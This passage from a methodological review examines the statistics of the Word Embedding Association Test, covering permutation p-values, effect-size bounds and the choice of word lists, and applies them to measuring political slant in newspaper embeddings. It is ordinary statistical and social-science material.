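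Real cosines have many decimal places, so two different splits will rarely tie. But the real division always ties with itself, and that tie should count. If the labels mean nothing, the real division is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 70. When ties count, only the top three places give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so false positives occur 3/70 or 4.3 percent of the time. Under the strict inequality, the top four places qualify and the rate is 5.7 percent. With three words per party there are only 20 splits, and the strict version's false positive rate at the 0.05 threshold is 10 percent. The strict version also gives the top place a p-value of zero, which is wrong because chance can produce the real division.

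Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that a test of this kind that includes the real arrangement rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than the stated rate. One of their examples has the same form as WEAT's statistic, a sum over n cases minus a sum over n controls. If the 2n values are independent, continuous and identically distributed, the test is exact, meaning its false positive rate equals the stated rate at every threshold that corresponds to a whole number of splits.

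Counting the real division also means that the p-value can't fall below one divided by the number of splits:

| Words per target list | Equal splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |
| 16 | 601 million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 25 | 126 trillion | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The first draft of the 2017 study is inconsistent about what to shuffle. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe the p-value as the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the real one after shuffling the attribute words, but their formula splits the target words and uses a strict inequality. Later work follows the formula in shuffling the target words. Will Lowe's R replication package shuffles the target labels, keeps the attribute words fixed and counts only strictly greater values, according to its manual on r-universe, *Tools and replication materials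 for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024). Shuffling the attribute words would also be legitimate, but it would test whether "love" and "filth" are interchangeable given these politicians, and it could easily give a different p-value.

### Sampled splits and fitted curves

Nobody lists 126 trillion splits, so for long word lists researchers draw a random sample. If b of the m sampled splits reach the observed statistic, the obvious estimate of the p-value is b/m. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using this estimate usually produces too many false positives, and recommend (b + 1)/(m + 1) as a safe alternative. The extra one stands for the real division. (When the draws can repeat, the formula is slightly too cautious, most noticeably if there are few splits in total.)

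For a single test, the correction hardly matters. With 1,000 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected false positive rate is 5.1 percent. Omitting it causes problems when there are many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a geneticist runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get an uncorrected p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant however strict the correction for multiple testing.

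*Replication Replication*, on r-universe, reruns the ten original WEAT tests in Lowe's package with 1,000 sampled splits each, and six of the p-values print as 0. It runs the test of mental and physical diseases twice and gets p-values of 0.004 and 0.001. That test has six words per list, which allows only 924 splits, so listing them all would have taken less work than drawing 1,000 and would have given the same p-value both times.

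*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2017 study's published replication code drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to their statistics and read the p-value off the tail of the curve. This explains how the 2017 study could report p-values of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, when counting 100,000 splits cannot establish a p-value below about 10⁻⁵.

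A p-value taken from the fitted normal curve almost restates the effect size d, so a large d and a tiny p-value are not separate pieces of evidence. Over all the equal splits, the statistic's standard deviation depends only on the number of words and the spread of their scores, and that spread is also the denominator of d. With n words per list, the observed statistic therefore lies d × √(n/2) standard deviations from zero. For flowers and insects, this distance is 1.50 × √12.5 = 5.3, and the normal tail beyond it is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, in line with the published figure. For maths and arts, the distance is 2.11 and the tail is 0.017.

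May and colleagues found that normality did not always hold in their data and returned to counting splits. Their code lists every split if there are 100,000 or fewer. Otherwise it samples 99,999 and adds one. In both cases it counts ties. For maths and arts this gives a p-value of 0.016, very close to the value from the normal curve, so the original approximation made little difference there. The approximation is less reliable with short lists. With six words per list, an effect size of 1.9 would get a p-value of about 0.0005 from the curve, less than half the smallest value that counting can produce.

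### Direction and the number of tests

The p-value in the formula is one-sided, because it counts only splits that favour X more strongly than the real one does. That suited the 2017 study, which took its predictions from experiments on people. A researcher studying a newspaper often has no firm prediction. If the researcher labels the better-treated party as X after seeing the scores, the real false positive rate is double the stated one.

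A two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction. When the two lists are the same length, swapping them in any split reverses the sign of the gap, so the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided p-value in the observed direction. In the example it is 8/70, or about 0.11. With three words per party, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level.

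A reversed association needs the same care. In a study of 24 languages, Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, treat a one-sided p-value above 0.95 together with a negative effect size as a significant association in the opposite direction. This is reasonable as arithmetic, since swapping X and Y would turn a p-value of 0.97 into one of about 0.03. But anyone who accepts both p < 0.05 and p > 0.95 as findings is running a two-sided test at the 10 percent level. (Mukherjee and colleagues also replace the sums in the statistic with means, which allows lists of different lengths. This is useful when one party has more well-known politicians than the other.)

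Studies of slant tend to run many tests. Testing 20 newspapers with five word lists each produces 100 p-values, and about five of these will fall below 0.05 by chance even if no newspaper is slanted. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0005. A test with six words per party can't reach that threshold, however one-sided the newspaper, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0011. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which May and colleagues use, is a little more lenient. It applies the full division only to the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold step by step for the rest.

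Their results include an example of how this affects short lists. On the GloVe vectors of the 2017 study, the career test has a larger effect size than the flower test, but only the flower test remains significant at the 1 percent level after correction for all their tests and models. The flower test's p-value could go as low as 0.00001 with 25 words per list, while the career test's could go no lower than 0.00008 with eight.

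### What a rejection rules out

A permutation test relies on exchangeability. If the null hypothesis is true, swapping the labels X and Y among the target words must leave the distribution of the scores unchanged. A low p-value is evidence against exchangeability. It can't be the probability that the words are exchangeable, because it is computed on the assumption that they are. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe the test as measuring the "(un)likelihood of the null hypothesis".

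Rejecting exchangeability also doesn't show why it failed. In Phipson and Smyth's formulation, the null hypothesis is that the observations are independent and identically distributed, and the alternative is that their distribution differs between the groups. Slant would produce such a difference, but so would many other things. The unpleasant words in the 2017 study include "cancer", "murder", "prison" and "poverty", and the pleasant ones include "diploma" and "vacation". Suppose that party Y's best-known politicians are the ministers of health and justice, while party X's are the ministers of education and tourism. A fair newspaper will print Y's names near the unpleasant words because those ministers' jobs involve illness and crime. The test may well reject exchangeability, and the rejection will be correct, because the two lists of names do appear near different words. The difference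 in word frequency described in the previous section would have the same effect.

Independence is also doubtful. Politicians from one party appear in the same stories and often in the same sentence, so events affecting the party in a given year move all their scores together. The permutation test treats eight such names as eight separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a newspaper has no consistent preference, but the year's news shifts all of each party's scores by a common random amount, which varies as much as the scores within a party do. For normally distributed scores, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would then find a significant difference about 28 percent of the time with eight words per party, and about 37 percent of the time with 25. Longer lists make the problem worse because adding words averages out the differences between individual words but not the shift they share.

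*Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) describes a similar problem in permutation tests of whether one word has a wider range of uses than another. Two equally broad words can still differ in meaning, in which case their vectors aren't exchangeable. Aligning the two sets of vectors before shuffling controlled the false positive rate better, but it also reduced power (the chance of detecting a real difference), with detection rates falling from 6.4–9.0 percent to 4.4–6.2 percent.

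A researcher can partly address this for political names by restricting the shuffling. If the names form natural pairs, such as leader with leader and finance spokesman with finance spokesman, the labels need to be exchangeable only within each pair. In the running example, pairing the words in order gives differences of 0.07, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.07, all in favour of X. Swapping labels within pairs allows 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, and only the real one reaches the total of 0.30, so p is 1/16, or 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value possible with four pairs, while eight pairs would allow 1/256.

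Other restrictions can make the test invalid. Hemerik and Goeman warn against using only "balanced" splits, which put half of each party's words on either side, even though these look the most neutral. The proof of validity requires the allowed rearrangements to form a group in the mathematical sense, so that doing one after another always gives a third allowed one. Unlike swaps within pairs, balanced splits do not have this property, and tests based on them reject too often.

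A more radical option is to change the null hypothesis. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) uses a "rotational null hypothesis", under which the vectors for names are aligned at random with those for other words. The procedure applies 10,000 random rotations to one set of vectors, reruns the whole search for associations after each, and compares the results with those from the unrotated vectors. Rotation preserves the angles among the names, so a tight cluster of party colleagues stays tight. A low p-value then means that the cluster points towards particular words more than it would under random alignment, which seems closer to what a student of slant wants to know. The test still doesn't separate hostility from subject matter, because a health minister's name would point towards "cancer" even in text that isn't hostile.

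### What the test holds fixed

Every split uses the same attribute words, vectors and corpus, so the p-value does not account for how the result might change with a different list of pleasant words, a second training run or another year of the newspaper. Later sections cover the uncertainty from training and from the sample of text.

At most, then, the p-value supports generalising to other target words of the same kind. This makes some sense for flowers, because the 25 names are a fair selection from a much larger number. A low p-value suggests that another 25 would also be more closely associated with pleasant words than insect names are. Even that inference is generous, because nobody drew the names at random. May and colleagues decline to assume that their results extend to other words for the same concept.

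For political parties, there may be no wider set of words to generalise to. A party has one name, one leader and a handful of politicians whom the newspaper mentions often enough to give them good vectors. If the list already includes all of these, the p-value is still useful as a description of how cleanly the party labels sort these words, but it doesn't estimate anything beyond them.

As an alternative, Lowe's package resamples all four word lists with replacement, 300 times by default, recomputes the difference in average scores each time and reports an approximate 95 percent interval. Because the pleasant and unpleasant words are resampled too, the interval includes some of the uncertainty from choosing them, which the p-value leaves out. The interval will be rough with four or eight words per list, and it still treats the vectors as given. But it is a better summary than the p-value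 because it shows the size of the difference in cosines and how much it depends on individual words.

### Counting mentions instead of words

Short lists also make real associations hard to detect. In their study of co-occurrence ratios, Valentini and colleagues ran a two-sided permutation test on each of a list of occupations, shuffling the eight female and eight male terms from the 2017 study. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. Only the two occupations with the strongest female association passed. The same scores follow the real share of women in each occupation fairly closely, so most of the associations that the test missed were presumably real.

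Variation among the gender terms makes it hard for an occupation to reach significance. "He", "son" and "boy" have quite different cosines with "plumber", and the female terms also differ among themselves. The smallest possible p-value is not the obstacle, because a two-sided test with eight words per list can go down to 0.00016. Among 50 occupations, a word that passed on its own would need a p-value of 0.001. For that, its average cosines with the two lists must differ by about two within-list standard deviations, which is a large difference for an ordinary stereotype to produce. A non-significant WEAT on a newspaper is therefore very little evidence that the newspaper is balanced. May and colleagues likewise argue that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

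Valentini and colleagues' alternative uses mentions as the sample. The logarithm of their co-occurrence ratio is approximately a log odds ratio, which has a known standard error. Dividing the logarithm by its standard error gives a test statistic. In the earlier example of "corrupt", the logarithm is −0.69 and its standard error is 0.17, so the ratio's logarithm is about four standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.00006. On Wikipedia, this test found most of the occupations significantly associated with one gender, apart from some with values near zero.

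The odds-ratio test differs from the permutation test partly in having more power and partly in answering a different question. With the gender terms held fixed, it tests whether the text contains enough mentions to establish a difference between them, whereas the permutation test holds the text fixed and tests whether the difference is consistent across the terms. An association that comes entirely from "she" and "he" could easily pass the odds-ratio test and fail the permutation test. The odds-ratio test is also easy to pass in a large corpus. With a hundred times as many mentions in the "corrupt" example, the standard error would be 0.017 and a ratio of 0.96 would be significant, though no reader of the newspaper would notice it. Researchers should therefore always report the ratio with the p-value. The odds-ratio test is still the more natural starting point for studies of slant, because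 researchers want to draw conclusions about the corpus.

### The charge of false confidence

The broadest criticism of WEAT's statistics comes from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*. WEAT first averages each target word's cosines, and they argue that testing these averages as if they were raw data "tends to manufacture false confidence". Averages vary less than the individual cosines, and two sets of cosines with very different spreads can have the same mean. They conclude that large effect sizes and low p-values can easily arise where there is no bias.

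They support this with a simulation. Each target group and each attribute list has eight words, and every cosine is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08, so there are no real associations. They picked one such sample with a test statistic of 0.39 and an effect size of 1.27, then generated 10,000 more and reported that around 38 percent had an effect size at least as extreme. If that were right, an effect size of 1.27 would be worthless as evidence, and so would several results in the 2017 study.

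The count of 3,800 out of 10,000 samples can't be right. If the cosines are independent draws from one distribution, so are the 16 word scores, and Hemerik and Goeman show that the permutation test is exact in this situation. With eight words per group, an effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a t statistic of about 3.25 with 14 degrees of freedom. Chance produces a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 0.6 percent of the time, so around 60 of the 10,000 samples should reach it.

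Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's plots give inconsistent p-values. When they list all the splits of their chosen sample, the p-value is 0.011 for the statistic of 0.39 and 0.0086 for the effect size of 1.27. The two should be identical, because relabelling the words doesn't change the standard deviation used in the effect size. In the 10,000 simulated samples, the p-value for the statistic is again 0.01, but the p-value for the effect size is 0.38. The axis for the simulated effect sizes also runs to 5.0, although the effect size (d) can't exceed 2. The simulation probably divided by the wrong standard deviation, so the plot shows something other than the effect size.

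The argument about averaging is also a weak objection to the p-value, because averaging shrinks the chance differences between words as much in the reshuffled splits as in the real one. In the simulation, a word's score has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.04, and the test statistic, which adds or subtracts 16 of these scores, has a standard deviation of 0.16. The statistic of 0.39 is therefore 2.4 standard deviations from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.015. This calculation starts from the raw cosines, and its result is close to the 0.011 from the permutation test.

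Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead run two t-tests on the raw cosines, one for each attribute list, and get p-values of 0.02 for the first and 0.22 for the second. They call 0.02 more than ten times the permutation p-value, but by their own figures it is about twice that value. Neither t-test measures the difference between the two lists, which is what WEAT tests. As they say, their sample looks unremarkable when plotted, but they chose it because it was unusual, and one null sample in a hundred should have a p-value of 0.01 or less.

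Other parts of the critique are correct. The permutation test ignores variation among the attribute words, published word lists are often short, and few studies include control words, without which a cosine is hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add two control lists, one of neutral words and one of words about people that carry no stereotype. In vectors trained on Reddit, gender words had an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of around 0.6 from the stereotypes of both their own gender and the other, compared with around 0.9 from the control words. The gender words are close to gendered vocabulary in general, and it makes little difference which gender a stereotype belongs to. A party's name could similarly be close to both "honest" and "corrupt" simply because people use both words about politicians.

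Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model of the individual cosine distances. For each target word, it estimates the average distance to four sets of words: the attributes stereotypically associated with the target, those associated with another group, and two kinds of control word. The model assumes that averages of the same type, such as those to associated attributes, come from a normal distribution around an overall mean. This pulls the estimate for a word with little data towards those of the other words. The prior for each overall mean is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which hardly restricts the estimate. The model produces a range of plausible values for each overall mean and for each word's averages.

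The model mostly gives wide, overlapping ranges when applied to published word lists for religion, race and gender and to two of the original WEAT tests. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that word lists this short usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. This conclusion goes too far because they judge by whether the ranges for two categories overlap, which they admit is a crude approximation. Two ranges can overlap even when the model puts the probability that one average is higher close to 1. The model also has no term for individual attribute words. If "greedy" is far from every religious word in the vocabulary, the model counts each of those distances as independent evidence, whereas a separate term for "greedy" would account for what they have in common.

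For flowers and insects, the model shows the associated words as only somewhat closer than the others, while WEAT gives a large effect size and a very small p-value. These results are compatible because the permutation test can give a low p-value for a small difference if it is consistent from word to word. In the replication with Lowe's package, the difference is consistent but small. The test statistic is 2.24, which over 25 words per list comes to a difference of 0.09 in average cosine.

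## The effect size and why large values are common

Flower names score only about 0.09 higher than insect names in average cosine, yet the published effect size for that test is 1.50. The formula divides the gap between the two groups' average scores by a standard deviation:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

For flowers and insects, the standard deviation must be about 0.06, and the gap looks large beside it.

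In the invented newspaper, party X's words average 0.045 and party Y's average −0.03, a gap of 0.075. The standard deviation of the eight scores is 0.058 by the population formula, which divides the squared deviations by the number of words, and 0.062 by the sample formula, which divides by one fewer. So d is either 1.30 or 1.21. Caliskan and colleagues do not specify which formula they used, but an example in *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*, a manual page for the R package PsychWordVec, reproduces their value for maths and arts with the sample formula.

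### A divisor that contains the gap

Psychologists usually report Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the standard deviation within the groups. Within the two parties this is 0.051, so Cohen's d is 1.48. WEAT's divisor is larger because it also picks up the difference between the parties. When the groups are equal in size, each group's average lies half the gap away from the overall average, and so

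variance of all scores = average variance within the groups + (gap / 2)²

In the example, 0.003344 = 0.001938 + 0.001406. The divisor can therefore never be smaller than half the gap, which means that d can never exceed 2. It reaches 2 only if all the X words have one score and all the Y words have another. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention this maximum in a footnote. With the sample formula the limit is slightly lower, at 2√((N − 1)/N) for N target words in total. This is 1.87 for eight words, 1.94 for 16 and 1.98 for 50. (The limit is handy for catching slips. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak write that the published effect sizes range "from 2.06 to 1.81", where the first figure should be 1.06.)

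With the population formula, d is also exactly twice the point-biserial correlation r, which is the ordinary correlation between the scores and a variable that is 1 for X words and 0 for Y words. In the example, r is 0.65 and its square is 0.42, so the party labels account for 42 percent of the variance in the eight scores.

For long lists, this formula converts WEAT's effect size to the within-group version:

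within-group d = d / √(1 − d²/4)

An effect size of 1.5 becomes about 2.27. With short lists, the difference between the population and sample formulas matters, and the exact conversion from the sample version is √((N − 2) / ((N − 1)/d² − N/4)). Applied to the 2017 results, it gives:

| Test | Target words in total | Published d | Variance between the groups | Within-group d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
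| Flowers / insects | 50 | 1.50 | 57% | 2.27 |
| European American / African American names | 64 | 1.41 | 50% | 1.99 |
| Men's / women's names (career and family) | 16 | 1.81 | 87% | 4.9 |
| Maths / arts | 16 | 1.06 | 30% | 1.22 |

The two versions are close for maths and arts but very different for the career test, because WEAT's scale is compressed near its limit. An increase from 1.7 to 1.8 reflects a much bigger change in separation than one from 0.7 to 0.8.

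Some software switches between the two divisors without warning. The code of sweater (*Speedy Word Embedding Association Test*), another R package, uses the standard deviation of all the scores when the target lists are equal in length and the within-group one when they are not. Suppose party Y's second word is missing from the vocabulary, leaving four words against three. With the same divisor as before, d would rise only from 1.21 to 1.23, but sweater would switch divisors and report 1.49. Its option for converting d to a correlation also assumes the within-group standard deviation, so for maths and arts it gives 0.49 when the actual correlation is 0.54. PsychWordVec uses the standard deviation of all the scores by default and advises against the alternative.

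### One word on each side

Ethayarajh and colleagues examine the most extreme case in their Proposition 2. If each target list and each attribute list contains a single word, then d is at its maximum in one direction or the other, whatever the target words are. The proof takes one line. Call the two target words' scores s₁ and s₂. The numerator of d is s₁ − s₂, and the population standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

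d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

A researcher who compares only the names of two parties will get an effect size d of 2 or −2, even with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, because the length of the attribute lists doesn't affect the result. With the sample formula for the standard deviation, the two possible values are 1.41 and −1.41. If the two names have equal scores, d is 0/0 and undefined.

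To show what this allows, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared pairs of everyday words on gender, changing the attribute words each time. These are their results for two of the pairs:

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | d | p | Their reading of the first target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| door / curtain | girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
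| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |
| dog / cat | masculine / feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| dog / cat | actress / actor | −0.075 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| dog / cat | womanly / manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that "door" came out as more male-associated than "curtain" when the test used one pair of attribute words, and as more female-associated when it used another. They call both results highly significant and conclude that anyone can contrive the attribute words to get the result they want.

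The p-values do not support this. Two target words allow only two equal splits, the real one and its mirror image. The formula counts only splits with a strictly larger statistic than the real one, so it gives 0/2 when the real statistic is positive and 1/2 when it is negative. A valid test must also count the real split, which changes these p-values to 0.5 and 1, so no test with one word per side can be significant. Word order explains the "inconclusive" rows. The negative statistic for "girlish" against "boyish" means that "door" lies further towards "boyish" than "curtain" does, which agrees with the first row, and the p-value would have been 0.0 if "boyish" had come first.

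The criticism of d still holds despite this reply. "Dog" and "cat" differ by a negligible 0.001 on "womanly" and "manly", yet d is 2.0, the same as for a difference of 0.071. The reversal for "door" is also real, since "masculine" and "man" do not measure the same thing.

### Large values by chance

Longer lists weaken the effect described in Proposition 2 only gradually. Suppose that a newspaper treats two parties identically and that the scores of all the target words are independent draws from one normal distribution. The table shows how often d (by the sample formula) will be at least 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in either direction:

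| Words per target list | At least 0.2 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 52% | 29% |
| 8 | 70% | 33% | 11% |
| 25 | 49% | 8% | 0.4% |

The columns are psychology's conventional thresholds for small, medium and large effects. Caliskan and colleagues quote them only when describing the IAT, but later work applies them to WEAT. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) gives them alongside the definition of WEAT's d, and according to the documentation of sweater, users can read d like Cohen's d. With four words per party, though, almost three in ten tests on a perfectly even-handed newspaper would show a "large" effect.

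A bigger problem than the different divisor is that the thresholds came from research on people, whereas WEAT measures spread among a handful of words that the researcher chose, often because they were typical of their group. Eight unmistakably male names and eight unmistakably female ones vary little within each list, which raises d. Converting the thresholds to account for the divisor would hardly change them, since a within-group effect of 0.8 is about 0.74 on WEAT's scale.

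Significance testing then removes the small values. To reach a one-sided p-value below 0.05, d must be at least about 0.82 with eight words per list and 1.16 with four. Every significant result from lists this short is therefore "large" by the usual convention, and a literature of mostly significant results will contain few small effects.

The length of the attribute lists also affects d, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's objection to averaging is stronger here than it is against the p-value. Suppose that X's words score 0.05 higher than Y's on average, and that individual cosines also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.08, the figure in their simulation. Averaging over more attribute words cancels more of this random variation, so the divisor shrinks while the gap stays at 0.05. With long target lists, d will be about 0.60 with two words per attribute list, 1.06 with eight and 1.48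 with 25. The increase will usually be smaller with real words, because their associations also differ in ways that averaging doesn't remove. But two studies with attribute lists of different lengths can still report different effect sizes for the same text.

### Separation and strength

Dividing all eight scores in the example by ten gives averages of 0.0045 and −0.003 and a gap of 0.0075. The standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, so d is still 1.30. The p-value doesn't change either, because every split's statistic shrinks by the same factor, which keeps the splits in the same order. A reader of the second newspaper would probably notice nothing, but its WEAT result would be identical to the first newspaper's.

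Caliskan and colleagues accurately describe d as a measure of "how separated the two distributions" are. The strength of the association can differ tenfold while d stays exactly the same, so reading d as a measure of strength is unreliable, though common. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project on synthetic training data for Indian languages, treats a larger effect size as "stronger bias", and *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) equates larger values with a more biased embedding.

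Ono and colleagues found a similar case in real vectors when they tested GPT-2, an early language model whose vectors nearly all point the same way. The average cosine between random pairs was 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The test of European American and African American names still gave a significant d of 1.24, although the scores behind it almost certainly differed by at most a few thousandths.

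d is also an imperfect measure of separation. Suppose that party X's leader scores 0.20, its other three words score 0.02 and all four of party Y's words score 0.01. Every X word scores higher than every Y word, and the permutation p-value is 1/70, the lowest possible for lists of this length. But the leader's score inflates the standard deviation, so d is only 0.89, compared with 1.30 in the original example, where the parties' scores overlap.

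Studies should therefore report the raw difference in average scores next to d. This takes no extra work, since PsychWordVec returns both and sweater has an option for the raw difference. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses unstandardised differences in cosine throughout. For each year it measures how much closer words for home, work and politics lie to female terms than to male terms, and it resamples the words in each list to show how far the result depends on individual words. Readers could see from a raw difference of 0.0075 that an association is faint, which they could not see from a d of 1.30 alone. If studies also printed each word's score, readers could spot an outlier like the party leader.

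### Comparing scores between models

Raw differences also have a weakness when a study compares two newspapers, because the highest possible score differs between sets of vectors. Schröder and colleagues set two requirements for a score meant to quantify bias. The first is comparability, which means that the highest and lowest possible values must not depend on the attribute words. The second is trustworthiness, which means that the score may show "no bias" only if every target word is equally close to both attribute lists.

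They prove that the word score s is trustworthy but not comparable, while the effect size d is comparable but not trustworthy. They find that the Direct Bias, an older measure that averages the absolute cosines between words and a gender direction, is also comparable but not trustworthy.

The failure of s matters in practice. With 25 pairs of gender words, Schröder and colleagues found that the distance between the average attribute vectors, which sets the maximum score, was 0.198 in one language model, DistilRoBERTa, and 1.123 in another, the large version of BERT. A word that pointed equally clearly in the male direction would score more than five times as high in BERT. (They also give 5.206 for a third model, XLNet. This must be an error, because two averages of unit vectors can be at most 2 apart.)

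The proof that d is comparable shows that it always lies between −2 and 2, while the proof that it isn't trustworthy is a counterexample with four words. Suppose the words are politicians' names, and each party has one politician who scores 0.10 and one who scores −0.10. The party averages are equal, so d is zero, even though the newspaper is far from neutral about any of the four. This is a serious failure in a study of bias towards individuals, but zero seems the right answer in a study of slant between parties, since the newspaper favours neither party overall.

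Schröder and colleagues present comparability in this sense as a necessary condition, and it guarantees only that two scales have the same endpoints. An effect size of 1.3 in one newspaper does not necessarily indicate a stronger association than 1.1 in another, as the division by ten shows. In their own experiment with job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model, stereotypically male and female jobs were more clearly separated in a short list than in a longer one, but d was lower for the short list. They conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but cannot measure its size.

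Their paper leaves the design of a better score to future work. An earlier draft of it, by Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, did propose one, called SAME. It divides each word's score by the distance between the average attribute vectors, which gives the cosine between the word and the direction from one list to the other:

SAME score of a word = s(w, A, B) / |m(A) − m(B)|

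This always lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the distance is 1.2, so the score for "rose" falls from 0.96 to 0.80. For a set of words, SAME averages the absolute values so that opposite leanings cannot cancel. It therefore meets both requirements.

The draft tests the word scores on BERT models trained further on artificial sentences that paired each occupation with male and female pronouns in known proportions. Five models trained with the same proportions should give similar results. The spread of their word scores differed by an average of 15.0 percent with WEAT's score and 12.1 percent with SAME, so SAME was a modest improvement.

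SAME is unsuitable for measuring slant because it averages absolute values, so a newspaper that praised both parties equally would get a high score. A researcher can keep the division but average the signed scores for each party and take the difference. Suppose two newspapers both show a raw gap of 0.075 between the parties, but the average attribute vectors are 0.5 apart in the first and 0.25 apart in the second. The adjusted gaps are 0.15 and 0.30, so the second newspaper separates the parties twice as far along its own scale of pleasantness.

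Even this adjustment doesn't make two sets of vectors fully comparable. If all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, as in GPT-2, no real word comes near the theoretical maximum of 1. Ono and colleagues tried to correct for this with whitening, a transformation that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. It changed the results for static embeddings too. In one set of GloVe vectors, the effect size for European American and African American names fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer significant, although the text was the same. Whitening brought GloVe's cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity but gave mixed results for word2vec, so neither the raw nor the whitened value is clearly correct.

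## Choosing the word lists for a political contrast

A researcher can also change the result of a WEAT by changing only the word lists. When the attribute words changed, "door" and "curtain" switched which was more associated with men and which with women. A political contrast leaves even more room for this because there is no agreed list of words for the left and the right.

The words in a good list all represent one concept, so that an average over them is meaningful. They also have to occur often enough in the corpus to get stable vectors, and have the intended sense there. Flower names meet these conditions in almost any large collection of English, but political words often don't.

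Even a word central to the contrast can be too rare to yield a reliable vector. *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings* (Walter, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) used WEAT to trace antisemitism and anti-communism in German parliamentary debates from 1867 to 2020, with separate vectors for each period. The text for 1933 to 1942 has only 230,018 tokens, while every other period has at least 28 million. "Jude" ("Jew") is most frequent in those years, at almost 6 per 100,000 tokens, but that is only about 14 occurrences. Walter and colleagues doubted that embeddings from small periods would be reliable, so they added a measure based on co-occurrence counts.

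### What each kind of list measures

The usual political test takes political terms as targets and evaluative words as attributes. Each choice leads to a different measurement:

| List | Example | What a difference reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party names | "Republicans" / "Democrats" | Treatment of the parties | Very few words per side |
| Politicians' surnames | "McConnell" / "Pelosi" | Treatment of these people and their offices | Dates quickly |
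| Group labels | "conservatives" / "liberals" | Treatment of people with these views | Other senses |
| Issue terms | "pro-life" / "pro-choice" | Whose vocabulary appears nearby | Many are phrases |
| Pleasant and unpleasant words | "love" / "filth" | General tone | Mixes tone with subject matter |
| Trait words | "able" / "unable" | One kind of praise or blame | Misses the other kinds |
| Moral or economic value words | "generous" / "greedy" | Fit with a particular standard | People disagree about the standard |

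Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, built six contrasts for the same American news outlets, from ideology labels, party names, postwar presidents, senators, journalists and other public figures. Each contrast measures something different. For example, an outlet may write favorably about a party but harshly about the journalists on that party's side, because they are competitors. The list of other public figures excludes every name used in another list, so that it doesn't count the same people twice.

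Issue terms need particular care. In *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) distinguish polarity from sentiment: a term can mark its user as liberal or conservative while being neutral in tone. If party X's name lies close to "pro-choice", this is most likely because the party's politicians use the term or reporters describe their position. In either case, the association reflects the party's politics, which the newspaper may support or oppose.

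Evaluative words can also measure different qualities. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) uses separate word pairs for warmth ("genuine" and "fake") and competence ("able" and "unable"). A newspaper that presents a politician as able but cold would score positive on competence and negative on warmth, a difference that a general pleasantness list would hide. Walter and colleagues tested conservative against communist terms on general sentiment, political merit and propaganda vocabulary. Their positive words for political merit include "wirksam" ("effective") but also "progressiv", and the negative ones include "radikal". "Progressiv" and "radikal" describe political positions as well as merits, so the list assumes part of the political judgment it is supposed to measure.

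### How political words go wrong

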